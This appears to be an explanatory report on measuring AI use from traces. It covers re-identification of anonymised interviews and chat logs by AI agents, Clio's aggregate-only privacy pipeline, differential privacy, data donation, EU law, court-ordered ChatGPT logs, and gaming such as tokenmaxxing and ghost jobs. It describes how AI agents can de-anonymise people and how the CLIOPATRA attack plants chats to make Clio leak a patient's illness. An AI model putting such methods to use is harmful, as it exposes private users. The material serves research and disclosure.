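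Identifying someone from anonymised text used to take a determined person, which protected most people. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well AI models can do it with web search. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews about work, each containing facts about a real person, and removed the names. The five best models identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. Wen and Li then took a sample of the interviews that models could identify and also masked places, organisations and other named things. At least one model still identified the person in 85 percent of these interviews.

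These figures are too high for ordinary people, because everyone in the test had hosted a public question session on Reddit and linked to a website about themselves. Of 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4 percent. Some groups, such as scientists, are much easier to identify, because a scientist who describes a project has often published a paper about it. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection. The interviews were self-reports, so asking people questions doesn't protect them if researchers publish the answers word for word.

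There is less evidence on real chat logs, because researchers seldom know who wrote them. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a test on logs from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 possible users. An AI agent combined an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of events, and correctly named one colleague. One success in such a small group shows that an agent can identify someone from chat logs, but not how often it would succeed.

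Chats can give away personal characteristics even when nobody finds the author's name. Zaman and Garimella deleted every message in which people stated their age, sex, religion or family role, then asked a model to guess from the rest. It got the country right for 95 percent of Indians but only 53 percent of Pakistanis, whom it often took for Americans or Britons. About 76 percent of its guesses about sex were right, compared with 66 percent if it had always guessed "man". It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It did not recognise anyone over 45 as being that old. An advertiser or employer who relied on these guesses would learn facts about some people but be misled about others.

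### Reporting only groups

AI companies mostly protect users' privacy by letting software read the chats and showing people only totals. Anthropic's system Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, does this in five steps, which *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes.

1. A model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants, while leaving out private details. The baker's chat might become "wants advice on telling staff that a business is closing".
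2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups together the answers with similar numbers.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, such as "Advice on difficult announcements at work".
5. Another check by a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

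Analysts see the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group. Tamkin and colleagues count information about a 15-person business or a 100-person village as private, even if it names nobody. They ran the system on 5,000 conversations, checked the final descriptions, and found no private information in them.

In 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only the groups the conversations were sorted into, not the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, but they traced one group to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic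 now plans to require many more users per group.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more capable attacker, who adds their own conversations to the ones Clio will summarise. They ran a copy of Clio on artificial medical chats. An attacker who knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom could learn the patient's illness in up to 65 percent of cases, though in fewer when Clio summarised more chats.

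Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so attackers would have to plant chats without knowing when the study would run, and random sampling would leave out most of them. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance. One of the three critics works at Google, which competes with Anthropic, but the team told Anthropic about the weakness and never attacked the live system.

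The protection also makes the statistics harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a badly worded question can put chats into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the chats. Its partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected faulty wording.

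OpenAI's method carries less risk of a leak because its models sort messages into fixed categories and write no descriptions. For its September 2025 study, the company removed personal details from about 1.1 million conversations before models classified them, and no researcher read a message, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* adds that the researchers used a "data clean room", which ran only pre-approved calculations and gave results only for groups of at least 100 users.

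National registers require a different arrangement, because economists such as Humlum and Vestergaard need to follow individual workers over time. Statistics Denmark keeps the coded records on its own servers. Approved researchers log in from their universities and work with the individual rows, but may take away only summary results such as averages. They can therefore check and link records in ways that Anthropic's partners cannot. But Danes have to trust that none of these researchers will look up a neighbour, though their employers and the threat of losing access discourage it.

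### Why noise hides small groups first

Reporting only totals can still expose someone. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70 showed low frustration and 29 medium, so the remaining one must have shown high frustration. Comparing two totals can also expose someone, even if each meets a minimum group size. If 101 people in a town asked about debt and 100 of them were under 90, both totals meet a minimum of 100, but subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one person aged 90 or over asked about debt.

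Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number to every published figure. The person running the system chooses how much one individual's data may change the chance of any published result:

chance of the result with Anna's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without her data

The same must hold with the two chances swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Anna is among the people counted could then become at most 23 percent sure after seeing the figure, whatever else they know about her. Removing names from the data does not set any such limit.

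For a count of people, the random number has a typical size of 1/ε, so an ε of 1 gives a typical error of 1. Each additional figure about the same people weakens the protection. If a researcher wants 100 figures and the total ε must stay at 1, each figure gets an ε of 0.01 and a typical error of 100.

| True count | Typical error of 1 | Typical error of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 5% | 500% |
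| 20,000 people | 0.005% | 0.5% |

The count of 20,000 is accurate enough whether it is the only figure or one of a hundred. The count of 20 is usable in the first case but useless in the second. Even the smaller error can obscure a trend. If the true count rises from 20 to 22, the random numbers added to the two counts give the difference a typical error of 1.5, nearly as large as the change. Counting chats instead of people requires more noise, because the noise has to hide every chat that one person may have contributed.

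Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 250,000 conversations in one week, that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002 percent. These are roughly 25 and 5 conversations, or fewer if part of the sample came from other countries. A typical error of 1 conversation would distort the smaller figure by about a fifth, and a minimum group size of 50 would hide both.

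Privacy protections that add noise or require a minimum group size work best for uses that are already well known, such as editing emails. Small groups, such as speakers of a minority language who ask a chatbot about suicide, are the first to disappear from the statistics, and they may be the people a health service most needs to know about.

Clio doesn't use differential privacy because Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply to written descriptions. Another system, Urania, offers formal privacy guarantees for summaries of chats, according to Annamalai and colleagues.

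### Asking people for their own records

With data donation, participants can look through their exported records before deciding whether to upload them, so researchers get consent as they would in a survey. Researchers can also ask about age, health or work, which company logs rarely contain. But they end up with complete histories, which are far more revealing than anything Clio publishes. To limit the risk, Voncken kept no link between his donors' chats and their survey answers.

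Many people refuse. The table compares four studies, with the share of those who answered a first survey and then provided usable records.

| Study | Record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Character.AI chats | 237 of 1,131 | 21% |
| Voncken | ChatGPT chats | 24 of 93 | 26% |
| Pew Research Center | Browsing history | 900 of 1,254 | 72% |
| Hu and colleagues | Services contacted, without content | 118 of 160 | 74% |

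People seem much less willing to share chats than a list of websites, even for the $20 that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues paid. But the groups weren't equally willing to begin with. Pew's participants belonged to a panel that already shared browsing data, and Hu and colleagues' students knew when they signed up that the study involved monitoring. Some people also drop out because they can't complete the technical steps.

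Refusals to donate chats distort a study most when they depend on what the chats contain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users turn to a chatbot for emotional support, and 10 percent of them donate their chats, compared with 30 percent of the other 900. Researchers would receive 10 histories from the first group and 270 from the second, so people who seek emotional support would make up less than 4 percent of donors, although they are 10 percent of users.

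### What European law offers researchers

People can donate their data only if they can get their records. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to a copy of their personal data, and in many cases to a machine-readable version. OpenAI also offers its export outside the EU, which allowed Zaman and Garimella to collect histories from four non-EU countries.

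The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to call the data they release anonymous. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board set three tests for anonymity: nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual. Anthropic judges its releases by these tests. Chat logs would often fail all three even with names removed.

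Researchers can also request data from platforms under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask for public data, such as posts that anyone can see, and since October 2025 they can also apply for internal data. They need to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. A national regulator checks the application and sends the request to the company, which can ask for changes if the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

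The research has to concern "systemic" risks in the EU, such as harm to children, elections or mental health. A study of AI companions and loneliness might qualify, but a study of AI's effect on programmers' pay probably wouldn't. Article 40 doesn't cover payroll firms, and it covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service as a platform or a search engine. Where Article 40 doesn't apply, researchers need people to donate their data or an invitation from the company, such as the one Anthropic gave its three partners.

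### When a court asks for the logs

American courts have obtained far more chat data than any outside researcher. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted. That requirement ended in September 2025.

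Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs without names. OpenAI had offered to search the logs and provide only the conversations that involved the publishers, but ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the offer. A higher judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

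Wang reasoned that removing identifying details and restricting by court order who may see the logs protected users well enough. The restriction probably protects them more, because a chat can reveal a lot even without a name.

OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If it held 20 billion and the sample of 20 million was random, each log had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. Someone with 1,000 logs would have had a 63 percent chance of having at least one in the sample.

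The publishers say that OpenAI blacked out so much of the sample that it was unusable, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs. Researchers face the same trade-off between privacy and usefulness whenever they remove details from chats, because the details that identify a person are often the ones that make the chat informative.

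Courts can also expose one named person's conversations. In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations that the mass shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had with the chatbot, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI.

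Survey answers can have better legal protection than company logs. American researchers who hold a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health can refuse a court's demand for answers that identify a participant. No such certificate covers the logs a company keeps for its own business. But those logs would be open to courts, hackers and advertisers even if nobody studied them, and a study that publishes only large totals adds little to that risk.

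## How traces are gamed and how they drift

People who know that a court, an employer or a teacher may read their records have a reason to change them. Some falsify a trace, for example by running an AI tool on pointless tasks to look like keen users. Others change their habits once they learn what the trace reveals, as writers do when they delete words that readers associate with chatbots. A trace can also become misleading without anyone intending it, when the company that keeps the record changes its product, its AI model or its definitions.

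### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, who helped write *Unobtrusive Measures*, argued in 1976 that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Social scientists now call this Campbell's law. One of his examples was police who had orders to reduce crime and recorded serious offences as minor ones.

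The economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar point about monetary policy a year earlier. Roytburg's article about Amazon, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (2026), gives the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a number stops being a reliable measure once people treat it as a target. Campbell's version also predicts that the work itself will suffer.

### Employees who run up their AI use

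heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. An internal leaderboard ranked employees by their use. Some employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their count of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, each about three quarters of a word. Roytburg reports that Amazon had told staff the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees thought managers looked at them anyway. Employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained about low AI use. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026 and said it had served its purpose.

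Staff at other large technology companies did the same. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce who used up tokens on purpose to meet usage targets. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that gave its leading users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user alone accounted for 281 billion. That is about 108,000 tokens a second, day and night:

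281,000,000,000 ÷ (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 108,000

Nobody can type or read that fast, so AI agents must have produced nearly all of it. Token counts also usually include text that a model rereads at every step of a long task. The count would be the same whether the top user was doing valuable work or none.

Inflated counts make AI look both more widespread and less useful than it is. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 developers use AI for real work, and 200 others send it a pointless request each week to meet an 80 percent target. The logs show an adoption rate of 80 percent instead of the true 60 percent. If AI makes the real users 10 percent more productive, comparing the 800 recorded users with everyone else will show a gain of only 7.5 percent, because a quarter of the recorded users gain nothing.

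Measures of whether a company uses AI are harder to inflate than measures of how much it uses. In Ramp's data on payments for AI products, a firm with an enormous bill still counts as one firm, but the whole bill counts toward total spending. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) quotes a consultant who said that large companies' token costs had been doubling almost every other month, and reports that many firms were reining in their spending by July 2026. Anyone who used spending to track how much work people do with AI would have seen a boom and then a slowdown, partly because of a fashion for high token counts.

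Amazon has since changed its guidance but kept the counts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Terk Terkowitz, a senior engineer there, called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity and warned against making them targets, but also wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Both statements could be true, since a measure can track output well as long as few people have a reason to inflate it. Terkowitz advised managers to ask the lightest tenth of AI users why they use it so little, and to check whether the heaviest tenth produce more. Checking the heaviest users' output makes faking harder, but questioning the lightest users gives people a reason to stay out of the bottom tenth, although he also told engineers that work which doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing".

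### Job advertisements with no vacancy

Economists often use online job advertisements to measure demand for workers, as Lambert and Schindler did in their study of AI and remote work. Some of the advertisements are for "ghost jobs", which the employer isn't trying to fill. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that the recruiting company Greenhouse puts ghost jobs at 18 to 22 percent of advertised jobs in a typical quarter.

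Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, reached a similar figure of up to 21 percent from 269,347 reviews of job interviews on Glassdoor. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled some of the reviews by whether they suggested a ghost job, and Ng trained a cheaper model on those labels to classify the rest. The reviews come only from people who got an interview, so the method misses advertisements that led to no interviews. It may also count real jobs as ghost jobs. One of Ng's example reviews describes a slow process in which nobody asked about the applicant's skills, which could equally be a badly run search for a real employee.

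The agreement between the two figures is therefore weak evidence for either. The Congressional Research Service's *"Ghost" Job Postings* (2025) notes that most estimates come from companies that sell hiring services, including tools that verify advertisements, and that these companies have published too little about their methods for anyone to judge the results.

Ghost jobs are common partly because they cost little. Ng describes a small manufacturer who paid the job site ZipRecruiter $400 a month for three advertisements when she needed one employee, so the other two cost her nothing extra. Employers may also want a pool of future applicants, or want investors to think the firm is growing.

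Ghost jobs distort trends only if their share of advertisements changes. If a country has 1,000 advertisements in each of two years and the ghost share rises from 10 to 20 percent, real vacancies fall by 11 percent, from 900 to 800, while the number of advertisements stays the same. Ng found ghost jobs most often in specialised industries and larger firms. Many jobs with high exposure scores are also specialised, so comparing them with less exposed jobs may not remove the error.

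The official American count of job openings comes from a monthly survey of employers, not from advertisements. Employers answer confidentially, so they can't use their answers to impress investors, and in this case self-report may be harder to game than the trace. Ng and the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) disagree, arguing that an employer with a ghost job could still meet the survey's definition of an opening, which requires active recruiting and a job that could start within 30 days.

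The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the survey, checked 91,809 employer reports from June 2021 to May 2022 and flagged 0.08 percent as probable overcounts. Its staff were looking for branches of one company that had reported the same openings twice, so the check would not catch an opening that the employer never meant to fill.

Since January 2026, the Canadian province of Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to state in public job advertisements whether a vacancy exists, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. This makes ghost jobs easier to identify, although employers can still break the law by lying.

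### Writers who avoid marker words

Scientists who use a chatbot to write may not want readers to notice. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of 1.3 million preprints from 2018 to 2024. Use of "delve", "intricate", "realm" and similar words began to fall in April 2024, just after other researchers had publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Use of "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also tends to use, kept rising.

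Another team attributed the fall to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop, but companies also adjust their models between major releases, so the timing isn't decisive. Geng and Trotta also note that the papers that exposed the falling words had 58 and 87 citations, while their own paper, which had pointed out "significant", had 11. But "significant" and the other words that kept rising are much more common, so readers may not find them suspicious even if they know about the research.

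Avoiding marker words takes almost no effort. When Geng and Trotta told a model to revise abstracts without using four such words, those words appeared less often than after an ordinary revision, but did not disappear.

Avoidance makes the excess-word method's estimates too low, while people who learn the words from chatbots and then use them unaided make them too high. Imagine that AI helps with half of all papers and always adds a marker word, and that researchers correctly forecast that 20 percent of papers would contain one without AI. The share with a marker is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60 percent, and the formula gives the right answer:

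(0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 50 percent

The table shows what happens if people adapt while the forecast stays at 20 percent.

| | Papers with a marker word | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 60% | 50% |
| Unaided authors pick up the words (20% → 30%) | 65% | 56% |
| Unaided authors avoid the words (20% → 10%) | 55% | 44% |
| Half of AI users remove the words | 40% | 25% |

In the last row, AI users who remove the words produce papers that contain markers only as often as unaided papers do. This does the most damage in this example because it hides their papers altogether.

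Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both effects and say it is unclear which is stronger. They believe that human vocabulary changes less, and more slowly, than AI changes the texts it edits. Their method is also somewhat harder to evade because their word list includes ordinary words, such as "these" and "potential", that few people would think to remove. Geng and Trotta likewise recommend measuring common words, including "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do.

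Researchers have also begun to study sentence patterns. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines the rise of antithesis, a construction that sets one idea against another, in papers on language technology. A construction is harder to replace than a word, but writers who learn that readers notice it can still avoid it.

### Google Flu Trends

A record can become misleading even if people behave as before. The standard example is Google Flu Trends, which from 2008 used how often people made certain Google searches to estimate how many Americans had flu, before official figures based on doctor visits were available. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013, Google Flu Trends put the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness at more than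 twice the official figure.

Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons why Google Flu Trends overestimated flu. Google had searched 50 million terms for the ones that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some matched by luck or because, like high-school basketball, they were popular in winter. Google was also constantly changing its search engine. It began to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably led healthy or mildly ill people to search for flu. Google made these changes to improve the product, not to distort the estimates.

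A simple projection from official figures that were a few weeks old worked better than Flu Trends, and combining the two worked better still. The search data were useful as an addition to the slower official figures, which could reveal when the search data had drifted.

### New models, new products and new labels

The words that chatbots use unusually often change with each model, as Yakura and colleagues found with "delve". Holzwarth and colleagues drew their list of 379 markers from words that became more common in abstracts in 2024, and confirmed that almost all were still more common in 2025 than before ChatGPT. If future models stop using these words, a researcher who keeps the same list will measure a decline in AI writing even if everyone uses AI.

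Product changes can distort both payment records and chat logs. ABC News reports that companies are looking for "model routing" software, which sends easy requests to cheaper models. A firm that installs it will spend less on AI even if its staff ask the same questions. Chat logs can change when users move to a product outside the published data, as programmers may have done by switching from ChatGPT to Codex.

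Companies also change the software that sorts chats. Suppose the old software labels 30 percent of June's chats as work and the new software labels 40 percent of December's that way, an apparent rise of 10 points. If the company runs the new software on June's chats as well and gets 36 percent, only 4 of the 10 points come from a change in the chats. A company can do this only with chats it still has, so deleting old logs to protect privacy makes the comparison harder.

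A survey that keeps its questions the same avoids this problem. Bick and colleagues asked the same task questions in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, and the mix of tasks people said they did at work correlated at about 0.98 between rounds. People could have made the same mistakes each time, but a sudden change in reported AI use would be hard to blame on the questions.

### Records with no person behind them

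AI agents now leave many of the traces that researchers used to attribute to people. Walker reports that recruiters handle about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Applicants can have software fill in applications for them, so the increase doesn't mean that three times as many people want each job. A weaker job market would also raise the number, and researchers can't separate the two causes from the count alone.

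Browsing panels have the same problem. If someone's AI agent visits 40 travel sites in their browser to compare hotels, the meter on the computer counts those visits as the household's. Comscore drops visits shorter than three seconds, but that rule would not remove pages the agent kept open for ten seconds. Bot filters work best on traffic that looks unlike a household's, but the agent uses the household's own computer and connection.

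Agents can also make it look as if people have long conversations with AI. A person may give one instruction, and the agent may then exchange hundreds of messages with a model. Counting the instructions people typed would measure human behaviour better than counting messages or tokens, but companies would need to record whether each instruction came from a person or a program.

### Companies that own the records

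A company can shape what outsiders believe about AI without falsifying anything, because it chooses which logs to analyse, how to sort them and when to publish. It may have reasons to do so, since a high share of work use may please investors and a high share of automation may worry politicians and the public. OpenAI's public series leaves out accounts bought by organisations. Google published its overall findings, but Bick and colleagues could not include Gemini in their comparison because the data on individual tasks are not public.

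Employers that sell AI have an interest in high usage figures from their own staff, because these advertise their products. Roytburg notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have also invested heavily in the technology they encourage staff to use, and that a rise in Anthropic's value made up nearly half of Amazon's recent profits. However, an analyst she quotes doubts that large technology companies account for a disproportionate share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

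AI companies can reply that they publish far more than they have to. Anthropic and OpenAI have released data on how people use their chatbots and described how they sort the chats, and Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies. Researchers have used the published data. Yin and Ogut's test of exposure scores, for example, relied on Anthropic's.

Outsiders can check such calculations but not the labels on the chats, and they can't tell what a company decided not to publish. Surveys such as Bick and colleagues' provide an independent comparison. Donated chats could too, if researchers sorted them with a company's published instructions. Companies could also commit to a publication schedule, as government statistical agencies do, so that outsiders would notice if they skipped a month with inconvenient results.

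### What it costs to fake each trace

The table ranks traces roughly from the cheapest to fake to the most expensive.

| Trace | How someone could fake it | Cost to that person |
|---|---|---|
| Token and chat counts | Leave an agent running | Almost nothing if the employer pays |
| Website visits | Run a script | Very little |
| Marker words | Tell the chatbot to avoid them | Seconds per text |
| Job advertisements | Advertise a job that doesn't exist | Often nothing beyond an existing subscription |
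| Payments for AI tools | Buy a tool and leave it unused | The price of the tool |
| Unscripted speech | Watch every word | Constant attention |
| Wage records tied to tax | Report a worker who doesn't exist | Tax on the invented wages and a risk of prosecution |

Changing a total can be much harder than changing one record. One author can easily remove "delve" from a paper, but each paper counts once, so the estimate for all papers changes only if thousands of authors do the same. One person's share of a token total has no such limit. Meta's top user made up almost half a percent of the company's total, about 400 times an average employee's share.

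Employers have reason to report pay carefully in wage records, because tax depends on it, but job titles usually don't affect tax. If a firm renames its junior programmers "AI coordinators", researchers may move them to a different AI-exposure group even though their work and pay haven't changed. Wage records also miss workers whose employers pay them in cash and report nothing.

Survey respondents can easily lie, but they often gain nothing by it. The risk of dishonest answers is greatest when surveys pay people to take part, since AI can now write the answers, or when respondents think their employer will see what they say.

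### Defences

Researchers can check for gaming by comparing traces that people would have to fake separately. An employee who runs an agent on pointless tasks raises the token count but doesn't complete more projects. Comparing a company's token logs with its AI bills wouldn't reveal this, because both rise when staff inflate their use.

Fixed definitions prevent a change in method from looking like a change in behaviour, but they can become outdated, as lists of marker words do. When researchers update a definition, they can publish results under both the old and new versions for a period, so readers can see how much of a change comes from the definition.

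Auditors can check a sample of records against something harder to fake, such as whether an advertised job led to a hire. The Bureau of Labor Statistics contacts employers again when their answers change sharply from one month to the next. For a company's chat logs, auditors need to read a sample under strict privacy rules or check the labels on chats that users have agreed to share.

Researchers can also keep some indicators secret. Geng and Trotta's results suggest this might help, since the words that became less frequent were the ones other researchers had publicised. Nobody else can check a secret list, but researchers could publish it when the study ends and choose new words for the next one. Anthropic similarly waits until after its studies to publish the dates they covered.
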